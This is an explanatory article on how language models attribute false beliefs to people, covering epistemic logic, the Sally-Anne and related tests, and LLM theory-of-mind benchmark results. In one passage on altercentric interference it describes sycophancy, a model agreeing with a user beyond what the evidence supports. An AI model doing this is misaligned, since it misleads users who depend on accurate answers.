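# How AI systems represent and report beliefs they do not share

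## What does it mean to represent a belief as distinct from a fact?

Belief attribution is stating or working out what another person or group, called the *holder*, believes. People do it when they explain why a friend went to the wrong restaurant or guess how a neighbour will vote. AI systems now do it routinely too, for example when a chatbot summarises a debate or answers questions about a novel. It relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to predict from them what those others will do. Attribution is hard when the holder is wrong, or the system takes the holder to be wrong, because an accurate description of the belief is then an inaccurate description of the world. For example, an AI mediator in a political dispute has to tell each camp what the other thinks, and often at least one of them is mistaken about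 something.

Suppose a voter believes that Measure 4, a proposal on her state's ballot, raises income tax, when it actually borrows money for school repairs and leaves income tax alone. An AI system that describes her position must distinguish four things: what is true about the measure, what the system thinks is true, what the voter believes, and what the system says she believes. Any of these can differ from the others. A system that has misread the ballot text will be wrong about the measure, and one that guesses the voter's opinion from her party may be wrong about what she believes. Even a system that is right about both can misreport her belief by writing that she "has concerns about the measure's fiscal impact", which is more polite but makes a different claim.

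A correct report can also hide a system's failure to distinguish someone else's belief from its own. If the system shares the voter's mistake about Measure 4, it will describe her belief accurately even if it only ever states its own view and attributes it to her.

The system is nearly always a language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. Developers build it in two stages. In pretraining, the network predicts the next word or word fragment at every point in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's billions of internal numbers to make the word that actually came next slightly more probable. The text comes from people who hold conflicting views. To predict it well, the network must continue an anti-tax leaflet as the leaflet's author would and a budget office's report as the budget office would, so at this stage it has no obvious view of its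 own about Measure 4. In post-training, developers turn the text predictor into an assistant by training it further on example conversations, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and problems with checkable solutions. The resulting assistant answers questions in a fairly stable voice of its own. "What the system thinks is true" means, roughly, what the assistant asserts in that voice when asked a plain factual question, with nothing else in the conversation pushing the answer either way.

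### Believing, knowing and the verbs for each

Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that deals with knowledge and belief, has a compact notation for the voter's situation. Let *a* stand for the voter and *p* for the sentence "Measure 4 raises income tax". Then Bₐ p means that she believes p, and Kₐ p means that she knows p. The two operators differ in one rule:

- Kₐ p → p. If she knows it, it is true.
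- From Bₐ p, nothing follows about p.

Let *s* stand for the system. If the system is right about both the measure and her belief, then Bₛ ¬p (it believes that the measure does not raise income tax) and Bₛ Bₐ p (it believes that she believes that the measure does). The first is a first-order belief, about the world, and the second is a second-order belief, about somebody's belief. They are consistent because p does not follow from Bₐ p. But p does follow from Kₐ p (she knows that p), so if the second belief were Bₛ Kₐ p instead, the system would contradict itself about whether the measure raises income tax.

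The position of the negation sign matters too. ¬Bₐ p means that the voter lacks the belief, as she would if she had never heard of Measure 4, while Bₐ ¬p means that she believes the measure leaves income tax alone. "She doesn't believe that it raises income tax" usually suggests the second, stronger claim, so a careless summary can attribute an opinion to someone who has none. Standard versions of the logic also assume that people believe everything that follows from their beliefs, which nobody does. If a higher income tax would mean a smaller pension contribution for the voter, she may never have made that connection, so attributing the conclusion to her would be a guess.

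Ordinary language marks the difference between Kₐ and Bₐ mostly by the choice of verb. "Know", "realise", "discover", "notice" and "regret" are factive verbs, which imply that what follows them is true. "Believe", "think", "say" and "suspect" do not. If Measure 4 does not raise income tax, "The voter realises that Measure 4 raises income tax" is wrong about the tax as well as the voter. "The voter does *not* realise that Measure 4 raises income tax" still implies that it does, and so does the question "Does she realise that it does?" Linguists call an implication that survives negation and questioning in this way a presupposition. The formula ¬Kₐ p has no such implication, since it is compatible with ¬p. A mediator that writes that one camp "realises" something while the other "thinks" the opposite has therefore sided with the first camp. That camp may be right, but a reader who wanted a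 report of both beliefs has been given one of them as fact.

Replacing one description of a thing with another usually keeps a true sentence true, but it can make a belief report false. If Measure 4 is on the second page of the ballot, and Measure 4 is the school-repair measure, then the school-repair measure is on the second page. Now suppose the voter believes that Measure 4 raises income tax. She has heard about a school-repair measure and likes the sound of it, but she doesn't know that it is Measure 4. "She believes that the school-repair measure raises income tax" is then false, at least if the words are meant to capture how she sees things, and she would object to it. Philosophers call such contexts referentially opaque. They are a practical problem for a system that summarises, because summarising means rewording, and each rewording inside a belief report can add information that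 the system has and the believer lacks.

### How psychologists came to test for false beliefs

The notation describes a correct representation of a belief but gives no way to find out whether a child, an animal or a machine has one. That became an experimental question when the primate researchers Premack and Woodruff (1978) asked whether the chimpanzee has a theory of mind. Several commentators, among them the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1978) in *Beliefs about Beliefs*, replied that the obvious tests would not settle it. Bloom and German (2000), in *Two reasons to abandon the false belief task*, reconstruct the reasoning. Suppose A knows that there is chocolate in a basket and watches B search for food. A correctly predicts that B will look in the basket, but A could have made that prediction without thinking about B's mind, simply because the chocolate is there. Predictions based on B's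 beliefs differ from predictions based on the facts only when B believes something false.

Similarly, if Measure 4 on the ballot really did raise income tax, a system's statement that the voter believes it does would not be evidence that the system had modelled her.

Dennett traced the idea to a puppet show he watched in 1964, according to *An Intellectualist Fossil*, an episode of the podcast Neurodiving for which he was interviewed. He also concluded from the show that such tests should avoid verbal questions and look for spontaneous behaviour such as laughter. Psychologists adopted the first idea but mostly did not adopt the second.

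Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner created the first false-belief test for children in 1983. In their story, as retold in *Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001), a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a kitchen cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it to a drawer while he is away. When Maxi comes back, the experimenter asks the child being tested where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The right answer is the cupboard, because Maxi still believes the chocolate is there.

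The Sally-Anne task, which became the standard version, comes from *Does the autistic child have a “theory of mind”?* (Baron-Cohen, Leslie and Frith, 1985) and was designed to be simple enough for autistic children. The experimenter acts it out with two dolls. Sally puts a marble in her basket and leaves. Anne takes the marble and hides it in her box. When Sally returns, the experimenter asks the child the Belief Question, "Where will Sally look for her marble?" The child also answers two control questions: where the marble really is (the Reality Question) and where it was in the beginning (the Memory Question). If the child gets both controls right, a wrong answer to the Belief Question can't come from having lost track of the marble. The experimenter then repeats the scene with the marble hidden in the experimenter's own pocket.

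Baron-Cohen and colleagues tested 27 typically developing children with an average age of about four and a half, 14 children with Down's syndrome, and 20 autistic children. Every child answered every control question correctly on both trials. The Belief Question divided them:

| Group | Passed the Belief Question on both trials |
| --- | --- |
| Typically developing | 23 of 27 |
| Down's syndrome | 12 of 14 |
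| Autistic | 4 of 20 |

General ability does not explain the gap, since the autistic group had a higher average mental age than the Down's group on both verbal and non-verbal measures. The other 16 autistic children all answered the question about Sally by pointing to the marble's real location. On the second trial, that was the pocket and not Anne's box, so they had no fixed habit of pointing to a wrong container.

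Typically developing children make the same mistake when they are younger. Wellman and colleagues pooled 178 studies and found that preschoolers move from below chance to above chance with age, in different countries and across many variations of the task. A three-year-old who did not understand the question would guess and be right about half the time, but three-year-olds tend to choose the real location. The lecture notes *Knowledge of Mind* point out from the same data that these children do about as badly when asked what they themselves used to believe. A child who has just found candies in a crayon box will often deny having expected crayons.

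Researchers disagree about what the younger children lack. Wellman and colleagues concluded that a real conceptual change takes place in the preschool years, with children first understanding that people want things and only later that people have beliefs about the world that can be wrong. To make claims of this kind exact, Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, propose treating a theory of mind as a small special-purpose programming language, with separate constructs for "knows", "wants" and "thinks". If a three-year-old cannot represent false beliefs, the child's theory would then be a different language from an adult's, and a researcher could write down precisely what the child gains in moving from one to the other.

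Bloom and German are more sceptical about what the task measures. A child who fails may have trouble with the story, the wording, or setting aside a vivid fact. Their best evidence is the false-photograph task, in which somebody photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the child has to say what the picture shows. This task doesn't involve anyone's false belief, yet three-year-olds fail it too. (Older autistic children pass it while failing Sally-Anne, which suggests that their difficulty is with beliefs.) Bloom and German add that children reason about minds well before they pass. In one experiment, two-year-olds who wanted a toy from a high shelf were more likely to name it and gesture towards it if their parent had been absent when it was put there. So failing the task is weak evidence that someone lacks a theory of mind. Bloom and German consider passing more informative, and write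 that success in a two-year-old or a chimpanzee would be big news. Language models now solve the classic version (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026, *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*).

### The curse of knowledge

Adults pass the Sally-Anne test easily, but the psychologists Susan Birch and Paul Bloom argued that the problem only shrinks with age. The *curse of knowledge* is the tendency to let what one knows bias one's judgement of what a less informed person knows. In *Children Are Cursed* (2003), they found it in three- to five-year-olds, most strongly in the youngest, and only when the child knew more than the other person. Children who knew less did not assume that the other person was ignorant too.

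Detecting the bias in adults required a finer measure than pointing, so Birch and Bloom (2007), in *The curse of knowledge in reasoning about false beliefs*, asked participants for probabilities. Participants read about Vicki, who puts her violin in a blue container and goes outside. Her sister Denise moves the violin and then rearranges the containers, putting a red one where the blue one had been. Participants gave the percentage chance that Vicki would look first in each of four containers. Some had read that the violin was now in the red container, some that it was in a purple one, and some only that it was in "another" one. This information should not have affected their answers, because Vicki did not have it. But people who knew that the violin was in the red container gave that container 34%, compared with 23% from people who did not know where it was, and they gave the blue container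 59% instead of 71%. Knowing that it was in the purple container had no significant effect. Birch and Bloom concluded that adults' own knowledge biases their predictions when they have a plausible way to justify the biased answer, such as the red container being where the blue one had been.

The finding has held up only in part. Bridgers and Frank, in *Replication of ‘The Curse of Knowledge in Reasoning about False Beliefs’*, ran the study online with 225 adults and found no significant difference between those who knew the violin was in the red container and those who did not know where it was. Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt (2014), in *Do Adults Show a Curse of Knowledge in False-Belief Reasoning?*, ran seven larger experiments. Their combined estimate of the effect of knowledge was 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.47 in the original study. In the largest experiment, with about 300 people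 in each condition, those who knew where the violin was gave the red container a 22% chance on average, and those who did not know gave it 17%.

Even that small effect may not be entirely a curse of knowledge. In one of the seven experiments, Ryskin and Brown-Schmidt added a condition in which Denise rearranges the containers and the text never mentions her touching the violin. The red container still got 29%, well above the 22% from people who had read that the violin was somewhere unknown. Neither group had secret knowledge about the red container that could have influenced their answers. It is probably true both that adults' own knowledge slightly distorts their predictions of others and that the violin story is a noisy way to measure the distortion. Participants also had no reason to care about the answer, so the results are little help in estimating how large the distortion would be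 on a subject like taxes.

The curse of knowledge may matter more for children. According to *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?* (2021), young children are as likely as older ones to pass a false-belief task that does not require them to overcome this bias. That result is hard to reconcile with Wellman and colleagues' conceptual change account. It suggests that three-year-olds may understand false beliefs but lose track of them when their own knowledge interferes.

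### Interference in both directions

The error in all these experiments is called egocentric interference, which means that one's own knowledge overrides the belief one should attribute to somebody else. In the ballot case, the system has read Measure 4, and when asked what the voter thinks it does to income tax, the system answers that she thinks it leaves income tax alone. More often the error would be partial. The system might report that she "worries the measure could affect taxes", which is partway between her belief and the facts.

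Altercentric interference is the opposite, where another person's belief distorts one's own answer about the world. For example, a system asked whether Measure 4 raises income tax might say yes, or that it is unclear, because the voter's opinion came earlier in the conversation. But if the voter is a tax lawyer who has read the text closely, her opinion is evidence, and the system should give it weight. Interference occurs only when the answer moves further than that evidence justifies. When the person who holds the belief is also the user, the result can look the same as sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user beyond what the evidence supports.

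A test needs both of Baron-Cohen and colleagues' questions, one about belief and one about reality, to detect both errors. The children who failed the Sally-Anne test answered the reality question correctly and the belief question incorrectly, which is the egocentric pattern. A system with the altercentric problem would do the reverse. If a tester asked only the belief question, a system that repeats whatever the voter said last would get full marks.

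## Do language models pass false-belief tests, and what does passing show?

Language models pass the classic false-belief tests, and the strongest ones have done so since 2023. Researchers have argued since then about what passing shows. The Sally-Anne story and its answer are probably in a model's training data, so the model could answer correctly without tracking what Sally saw. Much of the later research tests whether a model's answers change as they should when the story changes.

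### The dispute over the first results

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (first titled *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*), Kosinski (2023) gave language models forty new false-belief stories written by a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis. Half followed the Sally-Anne pattern, and half were "unexpected contents" stories, in which a container has a misleading label. In one of these, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate", can't see inside, and reads the label.

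The model then had to continue an unfinished sentence. "She can clearly see that it is full of" tests whether the model has tracked what is actually in the bag, and "She believes that the bag is full of" tests whether it attributes the false belief to Sam. In the first version of the study, GPT-3.5 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that the ability might have been a by-product of learning to predict language, since so much text describes people with differing beliefs.

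The Harvard psychologist Tomer Ullman replied in the same month. Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, kept Kosinski's model and procedure but changed details of two stories so that the character no longer had any reason to hold the false belief. In the best-known alteration, the bag is made of transparent plastic. Sam still reads the label, but she can see the popcorn, so she should believe that the bag contains popcorn. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 95% and "popcorn" 0%. Three other changes to the same story had similar results:

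| Version of the story | What Sam should believe | Probability GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original: opaque bag, misleading label | Chocolate | 99% |
| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | 95% |
| Sam cannot read | Nothing in particular | 98% |
| A friend she trusts has told her it is popcorn | Popcorn | 97% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | 87% |

In the other story, Mark moves John's cat from a basket to a box while John is out. When Ullman tested for Mark's belief instead of John's, GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the basket, even though Mark had moved the cat himself.

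The model's answers also changed for reasons unrelated to beliefs. For the transparent bag, Ullman tried a second unfinished sentence, "She loves eating", and GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn over chocolate by 58% to 36%. He had originally reported that it favoured chocolate here too, but later found that an accidental double space in his prompt had flipped the model's preference.

Ullman argued that a few failures of this kind should outweigh many successes. If a machine answers 5 × 5 and 3 × 7 correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, it has probably memorised some products rather than learned to multiply, and averaging its scores would hide this. Kosinski objected that eight altered stories, based on two of his forty tasks, are weak evidence of how often a model succeeds in general. He added that a model can fail for an irrelevant reason. GPT-3.5 might not have understood what transparency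 implies, just as a poor child can miss an intelligence-test item that depends on knowing what a regatta is.

Kosinski's revised study includes controls much like Ullman's. Each false-belief story has three closely matched versions in which the character is right, for example because she has looked in the bag, and all four versions are also presented in reversed form. A model had to answer all 16 prompts correctly to get credit for a task. GPT-3.5's score fell from 90% to 60% when Kosinski corrected the stories on reviewers' advice, and to 20% when he added the controls. The score of GPT-4, which came out after the first version of the study, fell only from 95% to 75%. Six-year-olds score about 75% in the meta-analysis by Wellman and colleagues, and Kosinski's scoring was stricter than is usual for children. So Ullman was right about the model he tested, but Kosinski's claim had much better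 support for GPT-4.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 the same tests as human participants, including newly written items that could not have been in the training data. People and models both scored at or near the maximum on false belief. The GPT models then failed Ullman-style alterations, as expected, but a separate group of 757 people also failed half of them. Ullman had assumed that such changes would be trivial for anyone with a theory of mind. If ordinary adults get an item wrong, a model's error on it is weak evidence that the model lacks the theory of mind adults have.

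Strachan and colleagues also found that GPT-4 often failed to state what a character probably knew even when it could infer it, an error that matters for any system that reports beliefs. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains when her friend Lisa visits and calls them horrible. Asked whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, GPT-4 usually answered that the story did not make this clear. When asked whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or did not know, it chose correctly every time. Llama 2 did better than people on the original question, apparently because it tended to answer that characters did not know, whatever the story suggested.

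By this time, researchers were worried that hand-written tests were too easy and too likely to leak into training data. In *Explore Theory-of-Mind*, Sclar, Yu and colleagues (2024) automated the search for hard tests. In their system, ExploreToM, a story is a list of simple actions, such as entering a kitchen, moving an apple, salting it, or telling somebody about it. A conventional program tracks how each action changes the world and what each character knows, including when someone watches in secret or is distracted by a phone. The program can therefore work out the right answers without a language model.

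The system then builds up stories a few actions at a time and prefers those with a low value of

f(s) = g(s) + h(s),

where s is the story so far, g(s) is the tested model's accuracy on questions about it, and h(s) is a penalty for stories that seem unlikely to end up meeting the researchers' requirements, such as a certain number of characters. In other words, it keeps extending the stories that the model is already getting wrong.

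ExploreToM searched for stories that language models fail on. On its worst of 18 sets of these stories, GPT-4o answered 9% of the first-order belief questions correctly, and on its best it answered 77%. Llama 3.1 70B scored 0% on its own worst set. The 9% figure became well known, but the search had selected those stories because GPT-4o failed on them. They were about people moving objects between containers and rooms, with no secret observers. Sclar and colleagues found that models often failed to track the physical facts as well, and a model that gets an object's location wrong can hardly work out who has a false belief about it. ExploreToM showed that a search could find simple stories that the models of 2024 failed on, but it did not measure how often those models would fail on a typical story.

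### Where the classic tests stand in 2026

Developers have since released *reasoning models*, which they train to write out intermediate steps before answering. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, tested GPT-5, Claude, DeepSeek R1 and Grok 3 mini. Since Ullman's stories had been online for years, they wrote a new one for each type of alteration. All the models got full marks on the first-order Sally-Anne task, and only Grok 3 mini made mistakes on the second-order version. The reasoning models did well on five of the seven altered stories, and Claude got full marks on all five. With its reasoning turned off, Claude lost marks on four of those five. In one case, it answered that a man who had filled a shoebox with toys and labelled it "nike shoes" would believe his own label, but corrected itself when the researchers asked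 why.

Almost every model still failed two altered versions of the task. In one, the containers are transparent, and in the other, the object sits on the containers rather than inside them, so anyone who walks into the room can see where it is. GPT-5 got half marks on the transparent-container version, and every other score was zero. In its reasoning on one of these stories, Claude called it a classic false-belief task and then wrongly gave the answer to the standard version.

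This looks like the shortcut Ullman suspected, but there is another explanation. De Haan and colleagues think these two changes are obvious only to someone who pictures the scene. An experiment by Pi and colleagues, described in Keller and Eisenmann's review chapter *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), supports this. When the text spelled out what followed from the bag's transparency, models avoided many of their earlier errors on Ullman's stories. They could apparently represent Sam's belief but had not worked out what she could see. De Haan and colleagues used only one story per alteration, so the exact scores mean little, but the same weakness appeared in a much larger study.

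*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) adapts 46 kinds of task from psychology into about 8,500 multiple-choice questions and compares 22 models. Llama 2 models from 2023 got around half of the questions right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max got more than 80%. On the types of task that earlier benchmarks had used, scores were bunched between 90% and 100%, so those tasks can no longer distinguish good models from very good ones. But on questions about what another person perceives, the median accuracy was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. This suggests that something in the questions systematically leads models to a wrong answer, rather than that they simply don't know the right one. Two choices in the study's method could have affected the scores. Tong and colleagues told the models to answer directly, without writing out any steps, and they used GPT-5.1,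 one of the models under test, to draft most of the questions before people checked them.

*CogToM* confirms that false belief is a relatively easy part of theory of mind for language models. Two years earlier, in *ToMBench* (2024), GPT-4 scored 75% overall, compared with 86% for people, but it beat people on the false-belief task.

Smaller models are a different story. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, examined 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They used 12 scenarios in 16 versions each. In half of the versions the character sees the object move and in half she does not. The researchers did not ask for an answer. They measured the probability that each model gave to the two possible next words and calculated

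log odds = log P(start location) − log P(end location),

which should be positive when the character missed the move and negative when she saw it.

Only 14 of the 41 models, or 34%, responded reliably to whether the character had seen the move. The best models were right on 74.5% of the passages and the average was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing and 82.7% for people. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in a model's size. These results are weak evidence about the leading commercial models, which are much larger and can reason before they answer. But they do show that it is not true in general that language models pass false-belief tests.

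Using the same passages, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, compared endings such as "John thinks the book is in the" with "John goes to get the book from the" in 17 open-weight models. The word "thinks" made the models more likely to choose the book's old location, which improved their accuracy when John was mistaken but reduced it when he was not. Larger models did better on the false-belief versions but worse on the true-belief ones, so a test with only false-belief stories would have shown only the improvement.

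This bias probably comes from the difference between factive verbs, such as "knows", and non-factive verbs, such as "thinks". A speaker who knows that the book is in the box would normally say that John "knows" it is there, so "thinks" suggests that he may be wrong. Trott and colleagues found that people show the same bias, to a degree within the range found across the models. The inference is reasonable in ordinary usage, but these stories already describe what John saw, and the choice of verb should not override that.

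### Conversations, nested beliefs and unstated ones

Change-of-location stories test whether a model can tell who saw what. Three other kinds of benchmark test further abilities that an AI mediator would need.

One kind of false-belief test uses conversations in which some people miss part of what the others say. The best-known example is *FANToM* (2023). Suppose three neighbours are discussing Measure 4. One leaves to take a phone call, and the other two look up the text and discover that the measure does not raise income tax. When the third comes back, a model's answers must reflect that she hasn't heard this, even though it is in the transcript. *FANToM* gives credit only if the model answers every question of a given type about a conversation correctly. Models from 2023 did badly on it. Using another group's data, De Haan and colleagues report that reasoning models have their largest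 advantage over most other models on this benchmark. They attribute this to the scoring, because a model that is usually right but inconsistent will rarely get a whole set of questions right.

Hi-ToM, also from 2023, tests nested beliefs, such as where Anne thinks that Bob thinks the apple is. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reviews early work in which accuracy dropped with every added layer, and another study in which GPT-4 did better than adults at six layers. The two used different materials, and a long chain of "thinks that" can test grammar and memory as much as reasoning about minds. Current models have little trouble with moderate depth. On de Haan and colleagues' stories with up to five layers, Claude with reasoning answered every question correctly and GPT-5 made mistakes only at the third layer. In political disputes,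 two layers matter most, because people in each camp have beliefs about what the other camp believes.

SimpleToM is about beliefs that nobody mentions. A model may correctly say that a character does not know something, yet fail to use this when it predicts what she will do or judges whether she acted sensibly. For example, it could say that the voter has never read Measure 4, then describe her vote against it as a vote against school repairs. Both answers should take into account what she knows, but only the first question asks about it.

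### Knowing what someone believes and acting on it

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, turned this gap into a general objection. They distinguish *literal* theory of mind, the ability to answer questions about what someone thinks or will do, from *functional* theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that person. In rock-paper-scissors against someone who always plays rock, a player with only the literal kind would predict rock but fail to play paper. Riemer and colleagues had language models play simple games against very simple partners. Some models predicted well but played badly, and some did the reverse. Since almost all benchmarks consist of questions, they concluded that the benchmarks measure the wrong thing. A survey of AI agents, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the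 gap between predicting and acting the "knowing-doing gap".

In the test from *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (Ackerman, 2026), a model plays a game with one teammate and two opponents. It reads a description of people entering and leaving a room and moving objects between containers, then learns that one player will have to name what is in a particular container. A correct answer earns that player's team a point. Before that player answers, the model can tell someone what a container holds or ask someone, either of which loses half a point, or it can pass and lose nothing.

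Suppose the teammate sees a ball go into the box and leaves, and an opponent then replaces the ball with a banana. If the teammate is the one who must answer, the model should give up half a point to tell him about the swap. If nobody has touched the box, or somebody has put the ball back, the model should pass. In other scenarios the model has left the room while others stayed, so it should ask, because its own information may be out of date.

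Ackerman tested 28 models released since May 2024. Without reasoning, every model older than GPT-5 performed at chance on all the tasks. The best recent models matched people on tasks about what others knew, but none did clearly better than chance at recognising that they themselves might lack knowledge. When allowed to reason before answering, the best models were close to perfect on every task.

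Two control experiments help to explain the failures. In one, the models answered direct questions about the same scenarios. In the other, they chose an action after reading a list of what each player knew. These are the average scores without reasoning:

| What the model has to take into account | Answering a question | Choosing an action | Choosing an action, with a list of what each player knows |
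| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the teammate's belief is false | 99.7% | 64.3% | 97.4% |
| Whether the teammate knows | 95.0% | 89.3% | 98.1% |
| Whether the model itself knows | 61.5% | 53.2% | 91.9% |

The first row exaggerates the gap, though it appears to illustrate Riemer and colleagues' complaint. The 99.7% is for a question about the content of a false belief. The 64.3% also covers scenarios in which the teammate is right, and a typical error there was to tell him something he already believed. The last column is more informative because it shows that models could act on the relevant beliefs when given them in writing, so they understood the rules and the incentives. They had difficulty working out those beliefs and using them in one step.

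The human comparison is weak because Ackerman recruited only ten people, through AI alignment discussion channels, and used them mainly to check that the tasks made sense. The most recent models he mentions are the Claude 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 series. Newer models have since replaced them, and performance on most of the tasks was trending upward.

Two other studies from 2026 suggest that the gap is closing. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) adapts ExploreToM so that the model has to bring beliefs about, by moving objects and sending characters in and out of rooms, rather than answer questions about who believes what. To make Liam believe wrongly that a clock is in the cupboard, for example, the model must let him see the clock there and move it after he has left. GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only one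 of six models to do better than the human participants, although its results varied more from one setting to another. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success on a false-belief task were about an eighth of its odds on the matching questions, as Riemer and colleagues would predict. GPT-5 showed no clear difference between the two.

In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used games to compare models with people. In one, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect, and the computer playing the employer adapts to what the employee seems to expect. GPT-5 earned about as much as people did. GPT-4.1 earned far less, 18.5 points on the study's scale, but when the researchers had it predict the employer's move before choosing its own, it earned 27.8, about the same as people. In rock-paper-scissors,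 GPT-5 adjusted to opponents of varying sophistication better than people did.

Writing something down before acting evidently helps models for more than one reason. It may let them use their literal theory of mind, which would fit the results for GPT-4.1 and the benefit of reasoning in Ackerman's game. But Gemini 2.0 Flash also earned more when it predicted first, even though its predictions were less accurate than a coin toss.

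Riemer and colleagues' distinction therefore holds up better than their pessimism about the models. How much the distinction matters depends on what the system is for. A system that reports what a voter believes only has to answer questions about those beliefs, so literal theory of mind is most of what it needs. A mediator also has to decide what each side needs to hear, which requires using beliefs that nobody has asked it about.

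### What a pass is evidence of

Hu and colleagues think that much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "having" a theory of mind. It can mean inferring the same mental states from someone's actions as people do, or inferring them by the same process. Researchers who report success have mostly tested whether models give the answers people give. Those who report failure, like Ullman, have mostly used altered stories to argue that models don't reach their answers the way people do, so both groups can be right.

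Whether language models pass false-belief tests is a separate question from what passing shows, because a test that works for one kind of subject can be trivial for another. Hu and colleagues give the example of the mirror test. An animal or child that sees a red dot on its forehead in a mirror and reaches up to touch it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could program a robot to pass by raising its arm whenever it detects a red dot, but nobody would conclude that the robot recognised itself or that the test was useless for children.

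For language models, the nearest equivalent is having seen the answers. Kosinski argued that memory of old stories could not explain success on his new ones, since a model would have to change its answer correctly across eight versions of each. This is a good argument against simple recall, but a weaker one against what Hu and colleagues call "training away", in which a developer keeps adding newly published test items to a model's training. This raises the model's scores without changing how it arrives at answers. Outsiders usually can't check for this in commercial models, but Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked the open OLMo models and found that their test scenarios were not in the training data.

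Altered stories can be hard to interpret because they also test abilities other than reasoning about beliefs. Hu and two coauthors, including Ullman, make this point about adversarial tests in general. A model that fails the transparent-bag story may have trouble reasoning about beliefs, or it may not understand that a person can see into the bag. The results on perception suggest that recent models often have the second problem.

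A model may also solve the standard tasks by a general, useful method that is not specific to minds. Sahin and colleagues found that models have similar internal responses to false beliefs and out-of-date photographs, which suggests that the models partly rely on noticing when a representation of any kind differs from the present state of the world. In *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, a published reply to Kosinski, Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025) recommend building up evidence by ruling out simpler explanations, such as learned associations, one at a time, as animal researchers do.

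How a model arrives at its answers matters because nobody can test every case, and the process determines how it answers the untested ones. If a system gave the right answer in every case, someone who only wanted accurate reports of beliefs might not care whether f′ = f. A model that tracks what each person has seen should cope with an unfamiliar story, while one that has learned "the absent character is wrong" will fail when the absent character is right. The evidence now suggests that the best models do something closer to tracking what each person has seen, at least when they reason before answering and the text makes clear who could see what.

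### What the tests leave out

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that most studies relied on false-belief tests, usually Sally-Anne or the unexpected-contents task. These short stories about things like marbles, cats and bags of popcorn are convenient because a model can't have an opinion about where Sally's marble is before it reads the text. It learns the marble's location and the evidence about Sally's belief from the same few sentences, and to work out what Sally believes, it has to set aside a fact it has just read.

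A model might already have a view about Measure 4, absorbed from many documents, and its developers might have trained it to correct exactly the mistake the voter is making. Its training would then push it toward the egocentric error much more strongly than in a story about a marble. We cannot infer from a perfect Sally-Anne score whether the model would resist that error.

The people in these tests are also invented, and they believe only what the story gives them reason to believe. ExploreToM can therefore calculate the right answers from what its characters have seen or heard. A real voter may have got her idea about Measure 4 from a leaflet, or from her memory of an earlier measure that did raise taxes. She may only half believe it, or say it mainly because her friends do. No program can derive her belief from a list of events. Unlike Sally, though, she can read a description of her belief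 and say that the description is wrong.

Everyone who reads the Sally-Anne story agrees about where the marble is, so Baron-Cohen and colleagues could use their reality question as a control. Whether Measure 4 raises income tax also has an undisputed answer, but whether the borrowing is wise does not, and a tester who marked either side's view of the borrowing as a "false belief" would be taking sides. If the word "thinks" alone makes a model more inclined to treat a belief as mistaken, a neutral sentence such as "opponents think the borrowing is reckless" could tilt the model's account against the opponents. A test about the location of a book would not detect this.

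## How does a model keep a belief apart from reality internally?

When a model reads "Anna believes the cup is blue; in reality it is red", it has to keep track of two colours for one cup and give the right one for each question. Its answers show whether it succeeds but not how. With open-weight models, researchers can record the numbers inside the network as it reads, change some of them, and see how the answer changes. Such studies suggest that the model stores "blue" and "red" in much the same way, and that the question determines which one it retrieves. The model seems to use the same mechanism for things other than beliefs.

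### Reading and changing activations

A language model represents each word or word fragment (a *token*) as a list of thousands of numbers (its *activations*), which it revises layer by layer. In each layer, *attention heads* copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. If the text ends with "Anna thinks the cup is", a head can copy "blue" from an earlier sentence into the activations of the last token, which the model uses to predict the next word.

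To read activations, researchers train a *probe*, a simple classifier that predicts, for example, whether a character believes a certain statement. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information but not that the model uses it. To test that, researchers change the activations and check whether the model's answer changes. In *patching*, they copy some activations from a run on one text into a run on another. They can also *ablate* an attention head by deleting its output, or *steer* the model by adding numbers that push its activations in a chosen direction.

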